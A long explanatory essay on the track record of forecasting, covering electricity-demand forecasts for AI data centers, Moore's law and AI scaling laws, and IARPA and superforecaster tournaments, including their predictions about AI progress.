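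Later events fit that suspicion. In the 1980s regulators refused to let utilities charge customers for some of the unneeded or badly managed plants, and in 1988 New Hampshire's largest utility went bankrupt after spending heavily on a reactor it could not yet charge for. Overestimating demand now hurt shareholders too, and forecasts came down. *NERC's Cloudy Crystal Ball*, an article in the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly, compared NERC's forecasts since 1983 with actual growth and argued that they had become consistently too low. The magazine's *Letters to the Editor* carried the objection that forecasters assume average weather, while the actual peak depends on how hot the summer was.

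But by then the forecasters had also seen ten years of slower growth, which was reason enough to lower a forecast. The federal Energy Information Administration, which doesn't build power plants, projected in 1985 that electricity sales would reach 3,026 billion kilowatt-hours in 1995. That projection, listed in the agency's *Annual Energy Outlook 2008 Retrospective Review*, was within 1 percent of actual sales. The utilities' caution did not last. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues studied twelve western utilities' forecasts from the mid-2000s and found that most had overestimated demand growth again, largely because they had overestimated economic growth.

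### The internet in 1999

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in Forbes that the internet already used 8 percent of American electricity, and computers of all kinds 13 percent. They expected half the power grid to serve the digital economy within a decade. Mills had worked out the figures for the Greening Earth Society, a group backed by the coal industry, which would have sold much of the fuel to meet that demand.

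Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, checked the estimate. For each type of device, they multiplied the number of devices by the power each one draws and the hours it runs, and found the internet figure about eight times too high. Their colleague Kaoru Kawamoto led a fuller count, which estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2 percent of American electricity, or 3 percent with telephone networks and electronics factories included.

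Berkeley Lab could refute the claim within months because the disputed figure described the present. If a forecast starts from a present-day figure several times too high, it will be wrong whatever growth rate the forecaster chooses, and researchers can show this without waiting ten years.

The laboratory's forecasts were less reliable than its measurements. In 2016 it projected that data centers' electricity use would stay flat, according to the web page *LBNL Data Center Energy Reports*. More efficient equipment had been offsetting the growth in computing, and it continued to for a few years. Then companies began filling data centers with AI chips, and by 2023 data centers used 4.4 percent of American electricity. People who remembered 1999 had good reason to distrust the first warnings about AI and electricity, but those warnings were right.

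### Forecasts for AI data centers

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which oil-importing countries founded after the 1973 crisis, covers data center electricity demand worldwide. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030* gives the agency's 2025 forecast, and the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives the 2026 update. Berkeley Lab covers the United States. RTO Insider's *Berkeley Lab* summarizes the lab's 2024 report, and Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) update it in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They multiply the number of servers that manufacturers ship by the power each one draws, then add the power used for cooling.

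Commercial forecasts have moved much more. The research company BloombergNEF raised its forecast of American data center demand in 2035 by 83 percent in about seven months, according to TechNews' *美國資料中心需求上修至 194 GW，2035 年將占全國 20% 用電* (2026). In 2021, PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, D.C., forecast that peak demand from all its customers would grow by an average of 0.3 percent a year over ten years. Its 2026 forecast was 3.6 percent a year, according to E&E News' *PJM trims projections of AI-driven electricity demand*.

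| Forecaster | Earlier forecast | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, world data centers | 945 TWh in 2030 (made in 2025) | 950 TWh in 2030 |
| Berkeley Lab, US data centers | 325–580 TWh in 2028 (made in 2024) | 464 TWh in 2028, 649 TWh in 2030 |
| BloombergNEF, US data centers | 106 GW in 2035 (made in late 2025) | 194 GW in 2035 |
| PJM, peak demand from all customers | growth of 3.1% a year (made in 2025) | growth of 3.6% a year, to 222 GW in 2036 |

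A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours and measures energy used, here over a year. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts and measures power at one moment. Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh is an average of 74 GW, but Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about half the grid capacity they request, so the data centers would need connections for 148 GW.

So far, forecasts of data centers' electricity use have been fairly accurate. The IEA says that data centers' consumption grew by 17 percent in 2025, in line with its projection. Smith and colleagues now estimate American consumption in 2024 at 192 TWh, at the low end of the laboratory's earlier range. In the four PJM zones with both forecast and actual figures, data centers drew about 8,170 megawatts at the July 2025 peak, 8 percent more than PJM had forecast that January, according to its May accuracy report (PJM 2026). These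 checks cover a year or less, though, and NERC's one-year-ahead forecasts in the 1970s would have looked respectable too.

Forecasts for 2030 still differ widely. In its 2025 report, the IEA projected that American data centers would use about 430 TWh in 2030, only two-thirds of Berkeley Lab's new figure, although the methods are similar. Much of the gap comes from how many AI chips each expects manufacturers to ship. Shipment forecasts are unstable. Between editions, one market research company cut its forecast of 2030 shipments by as much as half but raised its revenue forecast, because it now expected fewer but more powerful chips. Smith and colleagues had only worldwide totals for the chips that companies such as Google design for themselves, and counted them all as if they were used in the United States, which raises their estimate. They also calculate a case with 15 percent fewer chips,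 which gives 578 TWh.

### One project, several requests

A developer who wants one 500-megawatt data center can apply to three utilities and build wherever it gets connected first. If all three utilities include it in their forecasts, planners will see 1,500 megawatts of new demand. According to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Kicks Off Annual Process of Vetting Large Load Requests* (2026), PJM has no central queue for large customers and relies on utilities to report them. The problem also arises in Britain, where IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* counts 140 proposed data centers that would together need 50 gigawatts, more than the country's current peak demand.

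The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents household customers, complained that the utilities' requests far exceeded national forecasts and that their standards for including a project varied widely. Comparing the utilities' figures with national forecasts is useful because utilities gain from a high forecast and a national laboratory does not. But the utilities' forecasts would be too high even if each reported its applications honestly, because none of them can see which projects have also applied to other utilities.

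PJM began to filter the requests. Under the rules for its 2026 forecast, only projects with a firm contract count toward the auction in which it buys generating capacity (PJM 2025). PJM also assumes that a data center takes at least three years to reach full demand and then uses 70 percent of its stated capacity, unless the utility can justify a different figure. A utility that reports a 1,000-megawatt project thus adds 700 megawatts to the forecast over at least three years. Partly because of these rules, PJM lowered its forecast for the summer of 2028 by 4,414 megawatts, or 2.6 percent, but raised its forecast for the mid-2030s (PJM 2026).

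Even after filtering, PJM's figures look high. PJM expected data centers to add up to about 30 GW to its peak demand between 2025 and 2030. Berkeley Lab's reference case implies that they will add about 52 GW to average demand nationwide between 2024 and 2030. PJM's region has about 35 percent of North American data-center capacity, according to Stover and Patria (2026), in *LAS Meeting*, so a proportional share of that increase would be about 18 GW. Peak demand is higher than average demand, but data centers run too steadily for that to explain the whole gap.

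For the 2027 forecast, utilities must ask their customers whether they have applied elsewhere for the same project, and give state regulators a chance to comment. The question alone is a weak check, because a developer has little to lose by answering no. PJM also hired consultants, Charles River Associates, to make an independent forecast. Stover and Patria, who lead that work, compare lists of projects to separate true duplicates from alternative sites that a developer is keeping open. They also calculate national demand from the expected use of AI and cap it at what the supply of power, chips and materials allows:

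demand this year = (1 + growth rate) × the smaller of last year's demand and last year's cap

In Stover and Patria's forecast, demand lost to a transformer shortage one year does not return later as a backlog. They acknowledge that constraints can therefore lower the forecast but never raise it. PJM has corrected for utilities that may overestimate demand by using a method that tends to underestimate it, and the two errors would cancel out only by coincidence.

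### Contracts and capacity auctions

Developers have a much better reason to be truthful about how much power they need when they have to pay for a connection. In 2025 Ohio's regulator approved a tariff that requires large new data centers to pay, for up to twelve years, for at least 85 percent of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. A company that signs up for 1,000 megawatts and uses 600 pays for 850. The utility's list of requests then shrank from about 30 gigawatts to about 13, which suggests that more than half had been speculative. Such tariffs have since spread to other states, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. In the 1970s no customer had signed for the demand in utilities' forecasts, because utilities expected it to come from millions of households and factories.

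The incentive to forecast high still exists in a different form. Utilities still earn a set return on power lines, and in many states on power stations. In most of PJM's region, other companies own the stations and sell their capacity in an auction, and PJM uses its own forecast to decide how much to buy. A forecast that is too high can therefore raise bills years before anybody builds anything. In November 2026, consumer advocates and PJM's independent market monitor warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs and urged PJM to postpone its next auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

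The forecasts were already falling that month. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 megawatts of capacity for data centers, but after utilities lowered their forecasts, analysts at the bank Jefferies thought PJM might need as little as 630, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. This looks like the start of another series of downward revisions, but only to forecasts for the next few years. PJM's and BloombergNEF's long-range forecasts rose in 2026, whereas almost every revision in the 1970s was downward.

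Too little capacity is also a more serious danger now than in the late 1970s, when American utilities had plenty to spare. In September 2026, a study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator found that, in the worst case, PJM's region could have shortages on more than 13 days a year, over 100 times its planning standard (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). Such results depend on the demand forecast, so they cannot justify it, but they show how severe shortages could be if utilities plan for too little demand and the data centers arrive.

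High electricity prices may not slow demand as they did after 1973, because electricity is a small part of the cost of running an AI data center and chips are a much larger part. Physical shortages are a stronger limit. The IEA left its forecast for 2030 almost unchanged despite a surge in investment, because gas turbines, grid connections and memory chips were all scarce.

The new contracts do not remove the oldest risk, which is that a power station will outlast the demand it was built to meet. A contract may bind a data center's owner for twelve years, and the owner typically replaces its AI chips after about five, but a gas-fired power station can run for forty. If demand falls after the contract ends, the other customers may have to pay for the power station over the remaining twenty-eight years.

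## The semiconductor roadmap and AI scaling laws

The companies that read the chip industry's best-known forecast, Moore's law, could also make it come true. They turned it into a shared timetable, which they used mainly to coordinate their work. By contrast, when American utilities overestimated demand in the 1970s, their customers did not use more electricity to match the forecasts.

### Moore's projection

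An integrated circuit is a piece of silicon with many electronic components on it. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest when a circuit had about 50 of them. With fewer, the cost of the package was split among fewer components, and with more, too many circuits came out defective. Gordon Moore, who ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, noticed that this lowest-cost number was doubling every year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew a line through five points from 1959 to 1964. *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits* (Moore, 1965) extended the line to 65,000 components in 1975.

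If a number doubles every *T* years, then after *t* years it has grown from *N*₀ to

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*)

Starting from a single transistor in 1959, with *T* equal to one year, sixteen doublings give 65,536 components in 1975.

By 1975, the most complex chips had close to the number of components Moore had forecast. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) broke down the growth by source. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made them 32 times denser. Together these explain a factor of 640, which leaves a factor of about 100 for better design. Designers had already eliminated most of the wasted space, so Moore expected only another factor of four from design and thought the doubling time would lengthen from one year to two by about 1980. Over ten years, doubling every two years produces growth of 32 times, compared with 1,024 times for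 doubling every year.

This was a better way to forecast than extending the line again, but it turned out too cautious. Flamm (2004) notes in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* that memory chips then quadrupled in capacity every three years, or doubled every 18 months. People then called that rate Moore's law, although Moore never forecast it and it is only the average of the two rates he did forecast.

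### Why the industry wanted a timetable

A new generation of chips needs new circuit-printing machines, new chemicals, purer materials and a new factory. Different companies supply these, and each has to start work years ahead. Chipmakers must also decide how much capacity to build for markets that, as the policy think tank ICLE puts it, "may not exist yet".

Intel, which Moore co-founded in 1968, could keep to his schedule only if its suppliers did too. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues that Moore and his associates promoted Moore's law across the industry for this reason, and also used it to sell chips and outcompete other firms. Moore therefore had a strong interest in other people believing his forecast.

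As Japanese chipmakers overtook American ones in the 1980s, the Defense Department agreed to pay half of the $200 million annual budget of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip companies. In 1991 a government-backed workshop proposed getting about one generation ahead of existing forecasts by 2000. Spencer and Seidel (2004) recall in *International Technology Roadmaps* that companies thought this was technically possible but doubted that it would pay.

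The industry's trade association then wrote its own schedule, with Moore in charge. In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas, to agree on it. Their roadmap set targets at three-year intervals over 15 years. The smallest features on a chip, for example, were to shrink from 0.5 micrometers in 1992 to 0.1 in 2007. The participants even divided up the cost of processing a wafer (the disc of silicon from which factories cut chips), with 35 percent for printing the circuits.

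When the second roadmap was drawn up in 1994, many experts doubted that Moore's law could hold for another 15 years. But the group couldn't agree on a slower pace, so it kept Moore's law as its assumption. A forecaster who only wanted to be accurate would have assumed a somewhat slower pace. For coordinating an industry, though, a date that everyone accepts is more useful than a more accurate one that half the industry disputes. SEMATECH adopted the roadmap as its strategic plan, and the government used it to decide which research to fund.

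### How a published date comes true

Suppose a toolmaker must spend $100 million to have a machine ready for the next generation of chips, and will earn $150 million if chipmakers buy it. They will buy it only if nine other suppliers are also ready. The investment is worthwhile if the chance that all nine are ready is above two-thirds, so each must be about 96 percent likely to deliver on time. A toolmaker can hardly be that confident about nine other companies using only its own information.

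A roadmap helps because engineers from the nine companies took part in choosing the date. Each supplier knows the others have the same target and expects them to aim for it, so it invests in meeting it too. Chipmakers expect the new machines and order factories for the same year, since otherwise a rival will have cheaper chips first. The new generation of chips then arrives roughly on time, which gives everyone more reason to trust the next date.

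Competition could do some of this without a committee. Flamm suggests that before the 1990s chip companies kept to Moore's timetable because they believed their competitors would, even though a slower timetable might have been more profitable if every company had followed it. Moore came to see the law this way too. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes him as saying that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress".

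A self-fulfilling forecast can have more than one correct value. The chip industry seems to have had at least two, since a forecast of a new generation every three years or every two years could come true if enough companies planned for it. The industry switched from three years to two in the mid-1990s.

| Smallest feature | Date in the 1994 roadmap | Actual date |
|---|---|---|
| 250 nanometers | 1998 | 1997 |
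| 180 nanometers | 2001 | 1999 |
| 130 nanometers | 2004 | 2001 |

The 1997 roadmap adopted the two-year cycle. The 1999 edition called for a return to the slower cycle, but the industry ignored it. Spencer says in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) that the industry reached the 1-gigabit memory chip "not by jumping a generation but by speeding up the generations".

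Flamm doubts that anyone can tell how much of this came from organized research and how much from suppliers believing the announcement. Korean and Taiwanese competitors were also pushing American companies to move faster. But the direction of the error fits the companies' incentives, because a chipmaker loses more by being late than by being early, and a published date gives each firm a target to beat.

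### Targets the industry missed

IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* gives two opposed explanations for the trend. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks it is inherent in the materials, so people can do little to speed it up or slow it down. The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to a law passed by Congress, and says the industry's leading institutions agreed to uphold it because it helped them coordinate.

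The doubling began before Moore published his forecast, so the forecast cannot have started it, which supports Kelly's explanation. But a property of silicon would not explain why the pace changed several times, and Mollick (2006) finds the praise for Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy "curiously out of place" given its actual performance. Brock's explanation fits the 1990s better, though agreement could not remove physical limits. The 2001 roadmap projected that chips would run at about 29 gigahertz by 2016, but desktop processors still ran at about 4 gigahertz that year because faster ones overheated.

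Agreement also failed when toolmakers doubted that chipmakers would buy their machines. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, three of the toolmakers' largest customers, set 2012 as the date to begin moving to wafers 450 millimeters across. Toolmakers had lost money on the previous change of size, when they built the machines and chipmakers then delayed their orders. They were reluctant to take that risk again, so the move did not happen on schedule, and factories still use 300-millimeter wafers.

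Even the targets the industry met took steadily more research to reach. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If that growth was steady, the research effort doubled about once a decade. Moore's law held because companies kept hiring researchers, though a chart of chip density makes the trend look automatic.

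The American roadmap became international in 1997, when industry groups from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined, and the first international edition followed in 1998 (Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, *Issue of ITRS*). By 2016 only about four companies could still make the most advanced chips, down from around twenty in the early 2000s. Four companies can talk to their suppliers directly, so the roadmap had probably lost much of its use. In February 2016, *The chips are down for Moore's law* (Waldrop 2016) reported that the industry would soon stop pursuing the law, and the last international roadmap came out that July.

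The roadmap's final edition forecast that shrinking transistors would no longer be economical by 2021, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016). HPCwire reports that the edition still predicted Moore's law would continue for some time, since manufacturers could also stack circuits in layers. Intel had already postponed its next generation of chips from 2016 to 2017, and did not sell them in quantity until 2019. TSMC, however, was still shrinking transistors after 2021. The successor roadmap, IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020), includes a chart titled "Moore's Law continues unabated".

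### AI scaling laws

AI companies have a similar curve. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its error measures how badly it does so. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that the error falls smoothly as the computing used for training grows. The general form is

*L*(*C*) = *E* + (*C*₀/*C*)^*α*

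where *L* is the error, *C* is the amount of computing and *C*₀ is a constant. *E* is the error that no amount of computing can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and the rest is the reducible error. Kaplan and colleagues set *E* to zero and measured an *α* of about 0.05. Ten times the computing then multiplies the reducible error by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 percent. Halving it takes 2²⁰ times the computing, which is about a million.

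The formula assumes that developers divide the computing well between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of it on size, so that a budget ten times larger would buy a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind checked this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) with more than 400 models. They used a formula with separate terms for the model's size *N* and the amount of data *D*:

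*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

The best-fitting exponents were roughly equal, so model size and data should grow together, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the computing. The team then trained a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's largest on about four times as much data. The smaller model used the same amount of computing and did better on most tests. For two years, developers had been building models that were too large for their data, partly because they were following a well-measured curve.

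### What the curves tell an investor

A curve like this lets a company estimate how well a large model will perform before paying to train it. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI describes how it predicted its new model's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. Sam Altman, its chief executive, drew a much broader conclusion in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that one can apparently "spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains". A month earlier, OpenAI and its partners had announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centers over four years.

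The $500 billion cannot be derived from the scaling curve. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing the year before, and that the final training of the models it released took only a minority of the research share. The rest went to experiments and to running models for users, and a curve of training error does not predict the number of users. In July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a different reason for spending, telling investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. Utilities argue for spare capacity in the same way, and this argument would justify building more than the company expects to need.

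The curves also do not show which abilities a model will have. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 90 percent per step it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent per step it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden new ability. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). It explains some sudden jumps well, but to forecast one, a developer still has to know how each step improves with computing. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39 percent of cases.

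Developers now also train models by trial and error, rewarding correct answers. Devvrit Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), found that progress in this training follows an S-shaped curve, which levels off at a ceiling that depends on the training method. They could predict the results of a long training run from its early part. But a company that extends the curve for one method won't predict the gain from switching to a better one.

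### A roadmap without a committee

Chipmakers published a shared timetable, whereas AI companies keep their plans and latest measurements largely private. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 omits the model's size and the amount of computing used to train it. The closest equivalent to the chipmakers' timetable comes from a supplier, Nvidia, which in March 2025 announced its main AI chips for 2026, 2027 and 2028 so that customers could plan for them.

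The forecast can fulfill itself even when companies are secretive, because in Flamm's account of the years before the roadmap, companies only had to expect their rivals to keep up. But secrecy makes it easier for companies to overestimate their rivals, and it leaves suppliers unsure how much demand to expect. The chip roadmap existed to prevent mismatches like the present shortages of turbines and memory chips for data centers, in which buyers plan for growth that their suppliers have not prepared for.

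Progress in both chips and AI has depended on growing effort, but the effort has grown much faster in AI. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024) that the cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, costs rise 18-fold in a little over three years. Chip research effort took about four decades to grow that much. Epoch AI concluded in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) that a training run with 10,000 times the computing of GPT-4 would be technically feasible by 2030 if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. If the scaling exponent is 0.05, that increase in computing would cut the reducible error by 37 percent.

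If spending stopped growing, progress would slow but not stop, because chips get cheaper and developers find ways to train equally good models with less computing. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker (2025) assumed that developers need computing for experiments to find these methods. Using OpenAI's projections of slower growth in computing, they projected that AI models would be able to do month-long tasks reliably seven years later than the past trend suggests. They did not account for the possibility that AI takes over enough of the research to speed it up, which would shorten the delay.

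## Forecasting tournaments for US intelligence, and their use on AI

A chip company can help its own forecast come true, but an intelligence agency has little control over whether another country tests a nuclear weapon. It can still check how often its forecasts are right. American agencies rarely did, although they employed some 20,000 analysts. In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner blame a lack of demand, arguing that hardly anyone measures accuracy because governments, companies and the public seldom ask forecasters for evidence of it.

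In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of report, which stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States invaded five months later, and inspectors found no stockpiles. The evidence had been ambiguous, and much of the fault lay in the agencies sounding more certain than it justified. They probably also had a motive to err in this direction, because they had failed to stop the September 11 attacks a year earlier, and missing another threat would have looked worse than raising a false alarm. After the invasion they knew how much harm a false alarm could do, and had more reason to fund forecasts that were simply accurate.

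### Five teams and 500 questions

IARPA, a research agency that reports to the Director of National Intelligence, ran a forecasting tournament from September 2011 to June 2015. It asked nearly 500 questions about world affairs, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone within a year. Five teams led by academic researchers had to submit probabilities by 9 a.m. every day. They could use any method, and IARPA compared their results with those of a control group.

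The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited more than 20,000 volunteers and won the tournament. As an experiment, Mellers and Tetlock trained some volunteers but not others, and had some work alone and others in teams. A tutorial that took about an hour to read improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent over a whole year. They also put the most accurate 2 percent of volunteers, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

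The project then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and moved the result away from 50 percent. It did this because each volunteer knows only part of the evidence. If several people arrive at 70 percent for different reasons, somebody who knew all the reasons would be more confident. One formula for the adjustment turns an average of *p* into

*q* = *p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

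With *a* = 2, an average of 70 percent becomes about 84 percent.

The project beat the control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second. It beat its university rivals by 30 to 70 percent, and after two years IARPA dropped the other teams. Tetlock and Gardner add that the project outperformed professional analysts who had access to classified information. This result is harder to interpret because the analysts traded on an internal prediction market, while the project used its best method of combining forecasts. The gap may partly reflect that difference in method rather than the forecasters' skill.

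### What the Brier score rewards

The tournament used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability *f* and the outcome *x*:

score = (*f* − *x*)²

Here *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and a lower score is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 every time.

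Analysts get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an analyst believes that a coup has a 70 percent chance. If the analyst reports 70 percent, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. Reporting 100 percent to sound decisive gives an expected score of 0.30, and reporting 50 percent to avoid blame gives 0.25. In general, if the analyst believes the probability is *p* and reports *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*.

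A forecaster rewarded only for a good Brier score has no reason to lean toward the error that hurts the buyer less, whereas electric utilities did lean that way when they feared a shortage. The buyer can still add a safety margin to the forecast afterwards, and everyone can see how big it is.

This narrows the choice of questions. A judge must be able to say on a fixed date whether the event has happened, so "Will Egypt become more stable?" has to become a question such as whether the president will leave office before July. IARPA also had to compare the teams within four years, and most of its forecasts were for one month to one year ahead. The agencies' wish to measure accuracy had shortened the forecast horizon from decades to months, so the tournament could not provide evidence about long-range forecasting.

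### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

In earlier research, Tetlock collected experts' predictions about politics and economics from 1984 to 2004 and found that accuracy fell towards that of random guessing for events three to five years ahead. *Superforecasting* says there is no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

But Tetlock had also asked a few people to forecast further ahead, and the last of their forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same and answered 40 more questions about whether borders would change. The table shows average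 Brier scores over all three horizons. For comparison, the second column gives the score of somebody who knew how often such changes would happen, but not where.

| Subject | Same chance for every case | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.08 | 0.057 | 0.034 |
| Borders | 0.13 | 0.092 | 0.097 |

Both groups could tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Specialists in nuclear proliferation did much better than other people, but specialists in border disputes had no advantage. A likely reason is that a nuclear weapons programme takes decades and leaves traces, while a border can change because of one war that nobody has planned yet. Pakistan and North Korea were already well on the way to nuclear weapons in 1997, which makes their cases similar to Pierre Wack's example of a flood that can be predicted once rain has fallen on the upper Ganges.

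Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the danger of proliferation, since that danger makes their field important. Forecasters overestimated proliferation, but specialists did so less than non-specialists, so professional self-interest does not seem to have biased them. When specialists gave an event more than a 50 percent chance, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists.

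This is evidence of skill at long range, but there is not much of it. Only 15 of the nuclear forecasters were specialists, and they spent about a minute on each country. The researchers chose things that change slowly, and admit to "loading the methodological dice". The result also depends on there not having been a nuclear war. In 1997 the specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11 percent, and the others put it at 18 percent, so the non-specialists would have had the better record on that question if there had been one.

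There is far more evidence on shorter-range forecasts. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. Overall, events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, though forecasts in some of the most consequential areas were biased.

### The report that nobody scored

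The intelligence agencies also had their own long-range publication, *Global Trends*. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the National Intelligence Estimates, published it about every four years from 1997, usually for a newly elected president. Each edition looked some 15 to 20 years ahead. The 2021 edition offered five scenarios for 2040 without probabilities. The 2008 edition described how a new respiratory disease might emerge somewhere like China or Southeast Asia and spread around the world by 2025. It did not estimate the pandemic's probability and it warned of many other things, so it is impossible to say how much credit it deserves for anticipating COVID-19.

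A research agency needed scores to compare five teams. *Global Trends* is written for a new president, who needs an account of how the world is changing, which a list of 500 probabilities would not provide. Each method suited its purpose, but without scores, *Global Trends* had no track record to support it when it came under attack.

In May 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, who had earlier led the group that wrote *Global Trends*. In August Gabbard announced the closure of the group. Her office said that a draft of the next edition had broken professional standards and promoted a political agenda contrary to the president's priorities. After seven editions, nobody had figures showing whether the group's forecasts had leaned in any direction.

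Good scores might not have saved it, because the dispute was about politics. The agencies' internal prediction market had good scores and still closed in 2020. IARPA had paid to find out which methods work, but the agencies that were supposed to use them showed much less interest. Britain went a little further in using them. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* describes a government tournament there in which officials forecast anonymously, partly to keep attention on slower developments that the latest crisis would otherwise push aside.

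### Superforecasters and AI experts

Other institutions soon paid for forecasting tournaments too. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a funder concerned about risks from AI, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting site Metaculus, with horizons from six months to over six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, could score only 69 of them by June 2023.

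The most ambitious attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded and Open Philanthropy helps fund. Over four months, 169 superforecasters and specialists estimated the chance of disasters up to 2100. They first answered alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, and then in mixed teams. For questions whose answers nobody could check in time, the institute rewarded participants partly for predicting what others would say.

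The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group moved the other much, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting*, a commentary on the tournament, objects that such long-range answers are closer to opinion polls than to forecasts. That is a fair objection to answers nobody can score for decades, but the tournament also asked short-range questions, which could show whose judgment to trust.

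The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that came due first. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate on these questions. Individuals in both groups did much better than members of the public, but no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 percent. An AI reached that level in July 2025. Across this and three tests of language models, the superforecasters had given the actual results an average chance of 9.7 percent and the specialists 24.6 percent. These four results all depend on the same technology, so they are closer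 to one observation than to four. Both groups also overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

People who were more accurate on the short-range questions did not hold systematically different views about the risks up to 2100, so the tournament has not shown whether the specialists or the superforecasters are right about extinction.

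### Why good forecasters were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a wider set of AI forecasts against what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, since what they promised in six months took between six and eighteen. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that one-year forecasts of that year's test results were mostly close, except on a cybersecurity test, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

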